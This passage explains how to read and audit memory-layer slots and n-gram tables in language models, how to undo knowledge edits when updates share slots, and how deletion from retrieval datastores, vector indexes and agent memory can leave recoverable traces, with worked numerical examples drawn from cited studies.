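They studied a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 of these pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they ran the training sentences through the model and kept the 25 sentence openings with the highest scores. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key. Between 65% and 80% of the openings fitted a pattern. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text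 about TV shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features such as the last word, and keys in the upper layers more often matched topics.

Three examples out of 25 is a lenient threshold. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, got a much lower figure when one of them judged whether the top ten texts for each key had a clear pattern. Of 50 keys from the middle of a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, 36 had no clear pattern, six responded to a surface feature and eight to a concept. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activity into parts that are easier to label, did about the same, with no clear pattern in 35 of 50 cases.

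A label that accurately predicts when a key activates is still weak evidence of what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues also had a language model describe the texts that activated each key most strongly, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions scored 0.71 for Gemma's keys and 0.68 for the keys of a model with random weights.

Keys are easier to interpret in a memory layer because a token either reads a slot or doesn't. An engineer can list the passages that read a changed slot, much as Lin and colleagues marked where example sentences read the core set. The addresses in an n-gram table are already words.

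Some newer tables compute their addresses from hidden vectors. In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much those addresses reveal. Their layer, in a model that handles images and text, turns each hidden vector into 128 codes with 16 possible values each, and short sequences of codes determine which rows the model reads. The researchers used the ten reference images with the most similar codes to predict what an image showed. After they subtracted what image source and position alone could predict, this recovered 66% to 84% of what the same method recovered from the full hidden vectors.

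Some single codes had a recognisable meaning, such as one that raised the probability of a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%. Of the links between codes and concepts that the researchers could check on new images, 66% held up. These results help an engineer tell when the model will read a row, but they don't show what the row's contents add.

### Reading a value from the words it favours

Vocabulary projection scores every token against a single value, in the same way that the model scores them against its final hidden vector. If the rows of $E$ are the output embeddings, the projection of a value $v$ is

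$$p = \text{softmax}(E\,v).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with output embeddings (1, 0) for "Patel", (0.8, 0.6) for "Smith" and (0, −1) for "lamp". An update changes the value of slot 3 in the four-slot table from (0, 2) to (3, 0).

| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 0 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Smith | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.34 |
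| lamp | −2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The slot used to favour "Smith" and now favours "Patel". "Smith" also gained, because its embedding points in a similar direction.

Geva and colleagues compared each value's top word with the word that followed the text best matching its key. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers they agreed up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

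Values look more readable if they can stand for a concept instead of a single next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of 280 values. One GPT-2 value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the top tokens fitted a concept, compared with 23% for random vectors, and in GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The researchers then increased the weight of ten values in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, so at least some of the readings matched the values' effects on the model's output.

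Each value took an annotator 8.5 minutes on average, so reading the 500 slots of one trivia update would take about 71 hours.

Projection also works poorly in the middle of a model, because the output embeddings fit the hidden vectors of the last layer. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a test with facts stored as vectors that are added to a model's hidden vectors. The test projected each layer's stored vector and ranked the fact's own word among about 248,000 tokens. Halfway through the model, the word's median rank was about 70,000, and it reached the top ten only in about the last sixth of the layers. Lin and colleagues' memory layer is near the middle of their model, so its slots could hold a fact and still look like noise in a projection.

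### Why a row that works better can be harder to read

Li directly measured the readability of facts written into n-gram rows, using cosine similarity to see how closely each row pointed at the answer word. The closed-form write calculates a row in one step so that what it adds points towards the answer word's output embedding, while the trained writes use gradient steps. The recall figures come from a smaller model holding 100 facts for one user.

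| Way of writing the row | Similarity to the answer word | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.59 | 6% |
| Trained, one fact at a time | 0.16–0.18 (both trained methods) | 38% |
| Trained, all facts together | 0.16–0.18 (both trained methods) | 68% |

Li attributes this to training, which shapes the model's whole prediction, not just the score of the answer word. For example, suppose the hidden vector is (1, 1) just before the write, so the model favours "Smith". A direct write adds (1, 0), the embedding of "Patel". A trained write adds (0.6, −0.8), which has the same length but a similarity of only 0.6 to "Patel".

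| Word | Score before | Direct write, projected | Score after direct write | Trained write, projected | Score after trained write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Smith | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| lamp | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The direct write reads clearly as "Patel", but it raises "Smith" almost as much, so the model still answers "Smith". The trained write raises "Patel" without raising "Smith", so the model answers correctly. However, the trained write's projection ranks "lamp" first, although the model is very unlikely to say "lamp".

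The gate is another reason a trained row can be hard to read. *Let the Gate Decide* notes that an n-gram row determines both how far the gate opens and what passes through it. Li found that trained writes opened the gate from about 0.02 to 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the closed-form write. Some of the changes training makes to a row may therefore serve to open the gate rather than store the answer word. When a user's facts are trained together, their rows also have to work in combination, which can move each row further from its own answer.

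However, a similarity of 0.16 is larger than the roughly 0.03 typical of two random directions in a space of 1,536 numbers, the width of Li's largest model. The answer word could still rank high in a projection of a trained row, but the similarity alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Li could almost perfectly predict the direction in which a row changes the hidden vector. The change had a similarity of 0.999 to $W_V e$, the value computed from the row. An engineer can thus calculate what a row adds without being able to describe it in words.

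### What a single slot's readout leaves out

A fact is often spread over many slots. In a model trained on Wikipedia, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it. Zheng and colleagues found that all 128 codes together predicted concepts 2 to 12 times as well as the best single code.

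Zhao and Jones had a model recall a six-digit number from a long document and displayed the text behind each slot it read. Most of the slots held the right digits and some did not, but the model combined 16 slots and produced the correct number. These slots were easy to read because the layer had just written them from known text, so the researchers could trace each one to its source.

To read an update to a memory layer, an engineer can therefore project its total effect on a token, $\sum_i p_{n,i}\,\Delta v_i$ from the previous section, instead of projecting each slot separately. Small changes to 100 slots may each look like noise but add up to a clear direction.

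One slot can also have several meanings. Annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key in the Wikipedia model, and hash collisions give some n-gram rows several meanings. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, attributes the failure of their n-gram tables partly to such collisions. Training had closed the gates, and removing the tables made almost no difference. Projecting those rows could have produced plausible words that hardly ever influenced an answer.

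The gate in a memory layer can even reverse the reading of a slot. In the earlier gate example, one token multiplied the two numbers in a retrieved vector by 2.86 and −0.14, and another multiplied them by −0.14 and 2.86. If we leave out the final matrix $W_2$, the updated value (3, 0) becomes about (8.6, 0) for the first token, which strongly favours "Patel", and about (−0.4, 0) for the second, which slightly lowers "Patel". A slot in such a layer therefore has to be projected for a particular input.

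Later layers determine what the model can do with a slot's output. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, models with the facts in their prompt scored 0.94 on yes-or-no questions about them, where guessing scores 0.50. The paper concludes that the models could state facts stored as vectors but did not use them to answer such questions. Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary would not have revealed this limitation, even if the fact's word had shown up clearly.

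### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

Several editing methods choose which layer to change by first locating the fact. The usual technique, causal tracing, adds random noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the model's original hidden vectors a few layers at a time. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The layers whose restoration brings the answer back seem to carry the fact.

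Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then used ROME to edit each fact at a range of layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Facts that tracing located at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, were slightly harder to change there.

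The result also held for other editing methods and for erasing a fact. Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in other layers. On this view, tracing correctly finds where the model carries a fact, but an edit in a different layer can still change it. Their tests covered short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

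Later work has not settled the argument. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reported that edits lasted better when they targeted the components that look up facts, which suggests that the method of locating matters. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that edits at random locations could work as well as changing the whole model, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited location held the behaviour. Choosing layers is still a standard step, and *LOKI* (2026) lists it as the first phase of a typical editing method.

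With slots, the log already records where the new information is stored, so nobody has to trace it. The dispute matters for finding the old information. If an update makes the model say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, a reviewer may be able to read "English" in the changed rows, but "French" could remain in the ordinary weights or in other slots.

### What a reviewer can conclude

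Suppose a reviewer receives an update of 500 slots, logged as coming from a page about the sitcom *Rising Damp*. The reviewer can list which sample texts make the model read those slots and which words the changes favour. If the model reads the slots heavily on texts about banking, or the changes strongly favour the name of a company not mentioned on the page, the reviewer has good reason to investigate.

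Reading the top 30 words for each of 500 slots means reading 15,000 words, and some will look suspicious by chance. Even the random vectors in Geva and colleagues' tests had top words that seemed to fit a concept. The reviewer should read a similar number of unchanged slots the same way and compare the results.

A key's label also doesn't guarantee that changing the key will change what the label names. Ye and colleagues tested whether they could change one attribute of a thing, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. When they changed the Gemma keys associated with an attribute, the other attributes stayed the same about 95% of the time, but the intended one changed only about 1% of the time.

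Swapping one stored entry for another is a more direct test. *STEM* (2026) describes a model with a separate row for each token in each layer. Replacing the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" made a prompt about Spain produce nearly the same predictions as one about Germany. The equivalent test for an updated slot is to restore its old value and repeat the prompt, as in the previous section's removal test.

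| Question | What a readout can show | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts can the update affect directly? | Every text in a sample that reads a changed slot, if the keys are frozen and there is one memory layer | Whether the change is large enough to alter the answer |
| What did the update write? | The words it favours, if the projection is clear | Its effect when the projection is unclear, and whether the model can use the fact in reasoning |
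| Did it write anything else? | Unexpected words or texts that deserve a closer look | Whether a readout with nothing unusual is really harmless |
| Is the old fact gone? | Only whether the changed slots still favour it | Whether the model still gives the old answer to other wordings |

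## Can one update be undone when several share a slot?

An engineer can undo an update by restoring its slots' old values, as in the removal test described earlier, but this is exact only if no later update depended on those slots. If a later update changed the same slot, restoring the old value erases both changes. Subtracting only the first change keeps the later one, but the later change is then usually the wrong size.

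### Two updates to one slot

Suppose a slot's value is a single number, currently 1. Each update moves it halfway to the best value for its fact. (A gradient step does this if the loss is half the squared distance from the best value and $\eta = 0.5$.) The best value for fact A is 5, so update A moves the slot from 1 to 3. The best value for fact B is 9, so update B moves it from 3 to 6.

Someone then withdraws fact A. Without A, update B would have moved the slot halfway from 1 to 9, so a correct rollback should give 5.

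| Way of undoing A | Calculation | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the value from before A | Put back 1 | 1 | B is lost |
| Subtract A's change | 6 − 2 | 4 | B falls short by 1 |
| Restore, then run B again | 1, then halfway to 9 | 5 | Correct |

Subtraction fails because B's change depended on where the slot was when B arrived. B moved the slot by 3, but it would have moved it by 4 without A. In general, if $\Delta_A$ is A's change and $H_B$ holds the second derivatives of B's loss, the gradient that B sees after A is about $\nabla L_B + H_B \Delta_A$. Subtracting $\Delta_A$ therefore leaves an error of about

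$$-\eta\, H_B\, \Delta_A.$$

In the example this is $-0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = -1$. The error is small if A's change was small or if B's loss is nearly linear over that distance.

The error from subtracting an old update can grow as more updates write to the slot. In the example, each later update halves what remains of A, so ten of them would leave 0.002 of the original 2. Subtracting the full 2 at that point would do much more damage than leaving the slot alone.

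### Updates that share no changed slot

One update can also depend on another without writing to the same slot. Suppose a token reads slots 1 and 2 with a weight of 0.5 each, and both start at 0. Update A raises slot 1 to 4. Update B then trains only slot 2 until the token retrieves 4, which happens when slot 2 also reaches 4. If A is undone by setting slot 1 back to 0, the token retrieves only 2. Without A, training would have raised slot 2 to 8 so that the token retrieved 4.

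This kind of dependence is probably very common in memory layers, because a batch reads many more slots than it changes. Lin and colleagues estimate that a batch reads roughly 1,000 to 100,000 slots. If a later batch reads 10,000 slots at random out of a million, it has a more than 99% chance of reading at least one of the 500 slots that A changed. Most of these reads will have small weights, so the effect on any one later update may be slight. But you can't tell from a log of written slots alone that two updates are independent, and an exact rollback has to account for reads too.

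### Replaying the later updates

The remedy is replay. To remove update 40 of 1,000, an engineer would:

1. Use the write log to put back old values, newest first, until the table is as it was before update 40.
2. Skip update 40 and run updates 41 to 1,000 again, with the same batches and settings.
3. Replace the log entries for those updates, because their recorded old values included the effects of update 40.

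In Lin and colleagues' model, the result should match a model never trained on update 40, apart from rounding. With frozen keys, each batch would train the same slots again, so an engineer could skip the scoring and run only the gradient steps.

Replaying 960 updates takes 960 gradient steps, compared with one for the original update. A company that receives many withdrawal requests could collect them and replay once, starting from the earliest update being withdrawn.

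Keeping the data may be a bigger problem than computing the steps. Replay needs every document that came after the withdrawn one, though not the withdrawn one itself. Goyal and colleagues object to rehearsal, a related method that keeps retraining a model on old data to avoid forgetting, because it requires storing sensitive training data and a lot of extra computation. Replay for rollback needs the computation only when someone withdraws an update, but the company has to store the data all the time.

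### How often updates collide

If updates rarely wrote to the same slot, an engineer might accept the small errors from restoring old values. Suppose 1,000 updates each choose 500 slots at random from a million. The chance that at least one of the other 999 updates also writes to a given slot of update 40 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{999} \approx 39\%.$$

Other updates would also write to about 197 of update 40's 500 slots. Any two updates share 0.25 slots on average, but update 40 would share at least one slot with about 220 of the others.

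The overlap rises quickly with the number of updates and the number of slots each one changes. The rows below all use the same model of random slot choice, although the two experiments did not choose slots at random.

| Case | Slots per update | Slots in table | Updates | Average writes per slot | Share of an update's slots that others also write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 facts | 500 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
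| 1,000 facts | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 facts | 500 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Lin and colleagues, Wikipedia documents | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,824 | 18 | Nearly 100% |
| Qwen, medical exam questions (each table) | 512 | 16,384 | 11,250 | 352 | Nearly 100% |

### Uneven use

Models don't use their slots evenly, so the random model is probably too optimistic. Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, added product-key layers with 262,144 slots at layers 4 and 8 of BERT and measured slot use on new text. Almost every slot was among the 32 best matches for some token. But in the plain version, only 2.2% of the slots at layer 4 were ever the best match, compared with 84% at layer 8.

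Kim and Jung attribute this to slots going stale. Each training step changes only a few slots while the rest of the model keeps changing, so a slot that goes unread for a while fits the model less and less well, which makes it less likely to be read again. Starting from a model already trained without memory helped, as did keeping the feed-forward block and adding the memory layer beside it.

They also used KL divergence to measure how far the reads were from an even spread. A divergence of $D$ is what you would get if a fraction $e^{-D}$ of the slots shared the reads equally and the rest were never read. The last two columns below convert their results to that fraction.

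| Version | Slots ever the best match, layer 4 | Layer 8 | Equivalent even use, layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block replaced, trained from scratch | 2.2% | 84.1% | 20% | 41% |
| Block kept, trained from scratch | 75.0% | 81.0% | 22% | 49% |
| Block replaced, started from a trained model | 97.4% | 95.7% | 59% | 50% |
| Block kept, started from a trained model | 98.2% | 97.3% | 64% | 63% |

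If updates in a million-slot table were spread as unevenly as the reads at layer 4, the 39% overlap would rise to about 54% for the last version and 92% for the first. These are rough estimates because they assume that writes follow the same pattern as reads, whereas TF-IDF is designed to avoid the most widely read slots.

Later measurements are similar. *Differentiable Random Access Memory using Lattices* (2021) reports that a product-key table with 65,536 slots used 99.99% of them, but unevenly. Its divergence of 1.57 is equivalent to using about 21% of the slots evenly. The paper's own tables find slots in a different way, and use of the largest, with 4 million slots, was more uneven, equivalent to using about 8% evenly. A larger table therefore may not reduce collisions in proportion to its size.

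Text on one subject or task can concentrate the reads much further. Kim and Jung took the version that replaced the block and started from a trained model, then fine-tuned it on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Its reads on that task were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over 1.6% of the slots at layer 4 and 0.9% at layer 8. Part of the fall occurs because a small test set can't reach every slot, but they also suggest that fine-tuning groups similar inputs together so that those inputs read similar slots. A stream of updates about one company or one disease could end up sharing slots for the same reason.

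Developers can train a model to use its slots more evenly. Zhao and Jones add a loss that rewards spreading reads across the sub-keys on average, while letting each query stay selective. The loss moves the sub-keys, so using it during later updates would change the addresses of slots that already hold facts.

### When every row has been rewritten

Many updates can share a slot. In the Qwen experiment in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, 11,250 training steps made up to 5.8 million row changes in each table, or about 350 per row on average.

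With random selection, each row has a 1 in 32 chance of changing at each step. Of the 512 rows that a batch changed, only about 21 would still be unchanged after 100 more steps, and fewer than one on average after about 200 steps, which is less than 2% of the run. The true figures depend on the selection rule, because the KL rule may keep choosing the same rows.

A single batch's update can't be removed from such a table, even if a log recorded its change to each row, because hundreds of later changes started from values that included it. Training also went through the 60,000 questions three times, so removing one question means removing its part in three batches. Replaying the training without that question would have to start from the first of these batches, which on average means repeating 83% of the run.

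### Keeping updates apart in a memory layer

Background scoring steers updates away from the slots that the model reads for ordinary text. This protects the model's general abilities but does little to stop updates from sharing slots, and it may even increase the sharing. If half of one million slots are too heavily used to be chosen, 1,000 random updates have to share the other half, and the overlap rises from 39% to 63%.

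Choosing slots to limit forgetting may conflict with choosing them to avoid collisions between updates. Lin and colleagues' model forgot more when they scored slots against the trivia facts themselves, but this scoring should also have reduced collisions, because it favoured slots that few other facts read. A rule could count how often a slot is read both for other new facts and for what the model already knows, but their paper doesn't test one.

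Changing fewer slots is more promising. Some facts in Lin and colleagues' examples needed only 25 trained slots instead of 500. If each of the 1,000 updates changed 25 random slots, other updates would write to only 2.5% of any one update's slots, which is less than one slot on average. If each changed 100 slots, the number another fact needed, the overlap would be 9.5%. But an engineer doesn't know in advance how many slots a fact needs, and training too few would leave the fact unlearned. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting the number to each input as future work.

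A stricter rule would ban updates from writing to any slot that an earlier update had changed. If each update used 500 slots, a million slots would have room for 2,000 updates. However, an update can only use slots that the model reads when processing its text, so the best slots for later facts about a subject might already be taken. The model would also still read slots changed by other updates when processing that text, so undoing one update would remain approximate.

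### Penalties and private tables

EngramEdit's penalty on reused rows keeps most of each edit in sequences that no other edit uses. In the earlier example about Alex, deleting the changes to the two sequences used only by the employer edit removes nearly all of that edit. A small error remains at the shared sequence "of Alex", where the value is 0.08 but would have been −0.08 if the formula had been solved with only the hometown edit.

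An engineer can remove that error with little compute if the edit was in the most recent batch. Cai and colleagues compute every target in a batch before changing any vector, so the engineer can drop one edit's rows from the matrices and solve again without training. Edits in earlier batches are harder to remove exactly, because the targets for each later batch came from a model that already contained those edits.

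Li gives each user a separate table, so deleting that table undoes all of the user's updates and leaves no trace of the user in the model. Removing a single fact is approximate, because Li trains all of a user's facts together once there are more than about 30. Training them one at a time would make the changes easier to separate, but it gave much lower recall.

These errors are still small compared with those from undoing edits in ordinary weights, which have no separate rows to restore. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* reports reversing 50 of 100 edits in GPT-2. Afterward, the model's next word matched the unedited model's for 96% of the reversed facts, but the model kept the edited answer for only 74% of the edits meant to stay.

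### One key for each edit

SoLA, the method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, avoids shared storage altogether. Each edit gets its own small LoRA module, which adds trained matrices to a few layers of the frozen model. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the text to be corrected through the model and save the hidden vector of its last token as a key.
2. Train a new LoRA module until the model gives the right answer.
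3. Freeze the module and the key, and record that they belong together.

When a new input arrives, the first edited layer compares its last hidden vector with all the keys. If the nearest key is within 0.01, the model uses that key's module in every edited layer. Otherwise the original model answers. An engineer undoes an edit by deleting its key, or all of its keys if the edit covered several texts. The module stays in storage until someone deletes it too.

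SoLA freezes each edit's module and key after training, so later edits don't change them, and removing one edit should leave the others exactly as they were. MELO, an earlier method, groups similar edits around a centre and moves the centre as new edits arrive. In the paper's tests, the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO picked a different module from the one it had trained for an input, and the less accurate it became.

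An engineer can delete GRACE's entries one at a time, but this does not always fully undo an edit. In the earlier example about singers, deleting the third edit's entry would not widen entry A's radius again, so the reworded question that A used to cover would still get the old wrong answer. SoLA avoids this problem because it uses the same fixed matching distance for every key.

The published rollback test lists only five questions from ZsRE. The researchers corrected the model's answers to all five, then deleted the keys for four. All four went back to what they were before the edits. For example, the model had dated the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake to 20 February, the edit changed this to 9 July, and the deletion brought back 20 February. The answer to the fifth question, which asks who acted in *Blow Dry*, stayed corrected. The test doesn't cover rewordings or ordinary text, and one surviving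 edit is little evidence of how hundreds would fare. The design is better evidence that the rollback is exact.

SoLA's editing scores matched or beat those of the other methods in most tests. On ZsRE, it scored 0.73 on edited questions and 0.99 on unedited ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.96 for GRACE. On court cases, it scored 0.97 and 0.95, compared with 0.81 and 0.82. These tests used small models. The vectors of five questions and their rewordings also formed clear clusters when plotted, but the plot used T5. SoLA takes its key from the last token, as GRACE does, so it may have the same trouble with rewordings in models built like Llama 2.

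Keeping edits apart has other costs:

- The model uses only one module per input, so a question that depends on two edited facts can draw on only one of them.
- If someone corrects the same question twice, the two keys are identical, and the nearest-key rule can't tell which edit should win.
- Storage grows with every edit. With the paper's settings for GPT-2, a separate module for each of the 1,392 corrected sentences would add about 89 million numbers, or 6% of the model's size.

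| Design | How to undo one update | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layer, old values restored | Put back the logged values | Approximate, and loses later changes to shared slots | Errors grow with the number of updates |
| Memory layer with replay | Restore, then repeat all later updates | Exact, apart from rounding | Keeping all later training data and repeating the steps |
| Memory layer, fewer slots per update | Put back the logged values | Approximate, with fewer collisions | Some facts may not be learned |
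| EngramEdit | Remove the edit and solve its batch again | Exact for the latest batch, approximate for earlier ones | Facts that share all their sequences interfere |
| A table for each user | Delete the table | Exact for a whole user, approximate for one fact | Poor recall of new wordings and of large sets of facts |
| SoLA | Delete the edit's keys | Exact by design, shown on four deletions | Storage, and probably missed rewordings in larger models |

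## Does an external datastore make deletion simpler?

Deletion is simpler in an external datastore than in a memory layer because no entry depends on any other. SoLA gets the same independence by training a separate module for each edit, but a datastore needs no training, so an engineer can delete an entry without replaying anything. The hard part is finding everything else that holds the same information, such as copies, summaries and the model's own weights.

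### One prediction, before and after a deletion

To build the datastore for a nearest-neighbour language model, Khandelwal and colleagues run a collection of text through a trained model once and save one entry per token. The key is the hidden vector that enters the last feed-forward block, and the value is the token that came next. To continue a text $x$, the model computes the same kind of vector, $f(x)$, and finds the 1,024 nearest keys. Their squared distances $d$ give a probability for each candidate token $y$:

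$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}}{\sum_i e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}}.$$

The final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

The researchers tune $\lambda$, and 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text. There, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without any training.

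One of the paper's examples is a passage about a New Zealand rugby tour organised by Joseph Warbrick. It breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The paper lists four of the neighbours the model found. The last column shows the neighbours' weights after deleting the first entry, assuming these four were the only neighbours.

| Stored text ends with | Next word | Weight before | Weight after |
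|---|---|---|---|
| "Warbrick had a lasting impact on the" | development | 0.998 | deleted |
| "Glebe immediately made a big impact on the" | district | 0.00012 | 0.775 |
| "his impact on the" | game | 0.000034 | 0.219 |
| "The series has had a significant impact on the" | development | 0.00000092 | 0.006 |

The model alone gives "development" a probability of 0.124. With the Warbrick entry, the mixture gives $0.25 \times 0.998 + 0.75 \times 0.124 \approx 0.34$. Without it, the mixture gives $0.25 \times 0.006 + 0.75 \times 0.124 \approx 0.09$, which is lower than the model alone gives, because the deleted entry's weight goes to the remaining neighbours. After the deletion, "district" gets at least 0.19, although the Glebe sentence is unrelated to the tour.

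A datastore built without the Warbrick sentence would give the same prediction, so this deletion meets the standard for a rollback, with one small exception. To search quickly, Khandelwal and colleagues group the keys around 4,096 centres calculated from a million sampled keys. If the sample included the deleted key, that key still slightly influences which entries a search examines until someone recalculates the centres.

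Each entry comes from one source, but an article of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 entries, so the datastore has to record which document each entry came from.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

Many systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. This works even with a model whose hidden vectors the operator can't see. Once someone deletes a passage, the system can no longer retrieve it.

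*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model trained to read retrieved text. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in a database of almost 2 trillion tokens, and reads them through extra attention layers. It matched GPT-3 on a broad collection of text with 25 times fewer weights. But the researchers drew the training text and the database from the same collection, so deleting a passage from the database does not remove anything the weights learned from it.

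In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put legally riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a datastore from which its owners could withdraw it. They compared the model with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, using average perplexity on eight kinds of text, most of them poorly covered by SILO's training.

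| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 19.0 |
| SILO, one retrieved passage in the prompt | 16.9 |
| SILO, nearest-neighbour mixing | 12.0 |
| Pythia, no datastore | 11.3 |

Mixing closed about 90% of the gap. Each datastore held up to a billion tokens from the same source as the test, such as news articles for the news test. A company with less suitable text should expect to close less of the gap.

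Min and colleagues also measured how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book when the datastore held the other six, and again after removing those six. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 the model scored with no datastore. The books' influence on prediction had mostly disappeared, but the model may still have had access to some Harry Potter facts, since other books in the datastore could mention the series. The researchers also warn that a datastore doesn't remove the need for permission to use a text, or stop the model from copying that text while it is there.

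Later designs divide knowledge between weights and storage differently. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which each data owner trains a separate expert. The operator can leave out an expert without retraining the others, but this withdraws the owner's whole dataset rather than a single document. The models in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) learn during pre-training to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them.

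In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether one of these models forgets deleted facts. They made 12,228 deletions, each covering a fact and all its known aliases, and asked the model for the answer with the database on and off. With it off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, so its weights held almost none of these facts.

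With the database on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases for the database released with it, and in up to 13.6% for databases the researchers had built to be difficult. In the difficult databases, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States could leave another entry saying that the seat of government is Washington, D.C. The 13.6% is large because the model answered only about a third of these questions correctly before any deletion.

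### What stays behind

Software often only marks an entry as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages as vectors in ChromaDB, a common vector database, and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned the 500, but the researchers could still read all of them, almost unchanged, from its index file. One index type they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function.

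A vector is not readable text, but a model trained to turn vectors back into text can recover some of the original. One such model recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered almost nothing on real hospital notes, though it did better after further training on medical text.

Entries marked as deleted can also influence live searches, because the index still passes through them to reach other entries. For queries very close to deleted entries, 95% of the result lists differed depending on whether the researchers had marked the entries or removed them. Rebuilding an index can also change some results, so the deleted entries may not account for all of the difference. Still, marking an entry clearly doesn't achieve the exact deletion in the worked example.

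Rebuilding the index removes the entries from the live system but not from earlier backups. Encrypting the entries and destroying the key covers backups too, but only if the entries were already encrypted when the backup ran and no copy of the key survives. Chakraborttii and colleagues note that SQLite, a common database, leaves deleted keys recoverable from its free space. Saved search results need clearing as well. RETRO's developers, for example, precomputed the neighbours of every training chunk and stored them with the data.

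Information also spreads when a model writes its own notes. Several 2026 papers study this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks for users and keep a memory between conversations. If Alice tells an agent her new door code, and the agent writes it into a daily summary and then into her profile, deleting her message leaves both notes in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that everything derived from a message has to be deleted along with it, or the content can reappear.

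In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much information survives deletion. They planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-weight model write the agent's memory, and then deleted the messages that held the secrets. An attacker with every file and the current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Destroying a separate encryption key for each deleted message still left 67 recoverable, because the secrets were also in the model's notes. They also found that mem0, a popular memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

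Their remedy makes the key for each note depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying the key for Alice's message makes the summary and the profile unreadable as well, wherever the copies are, and the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The cost is that innocent notes disappear too. If a note draws on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about

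$$(1 - p)^f.$$

If each message has a $p = 1\%$ chance of being deleted, a note written from 4 messages survives 96% of the time, but one written from 100 survives 37% of the time. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of notes when the model wrote them from four messages at a time and 73% when it summarised whole sessions. The system can rewrite lost notes from the surviving messages, but it has to run the model again for each affected session.

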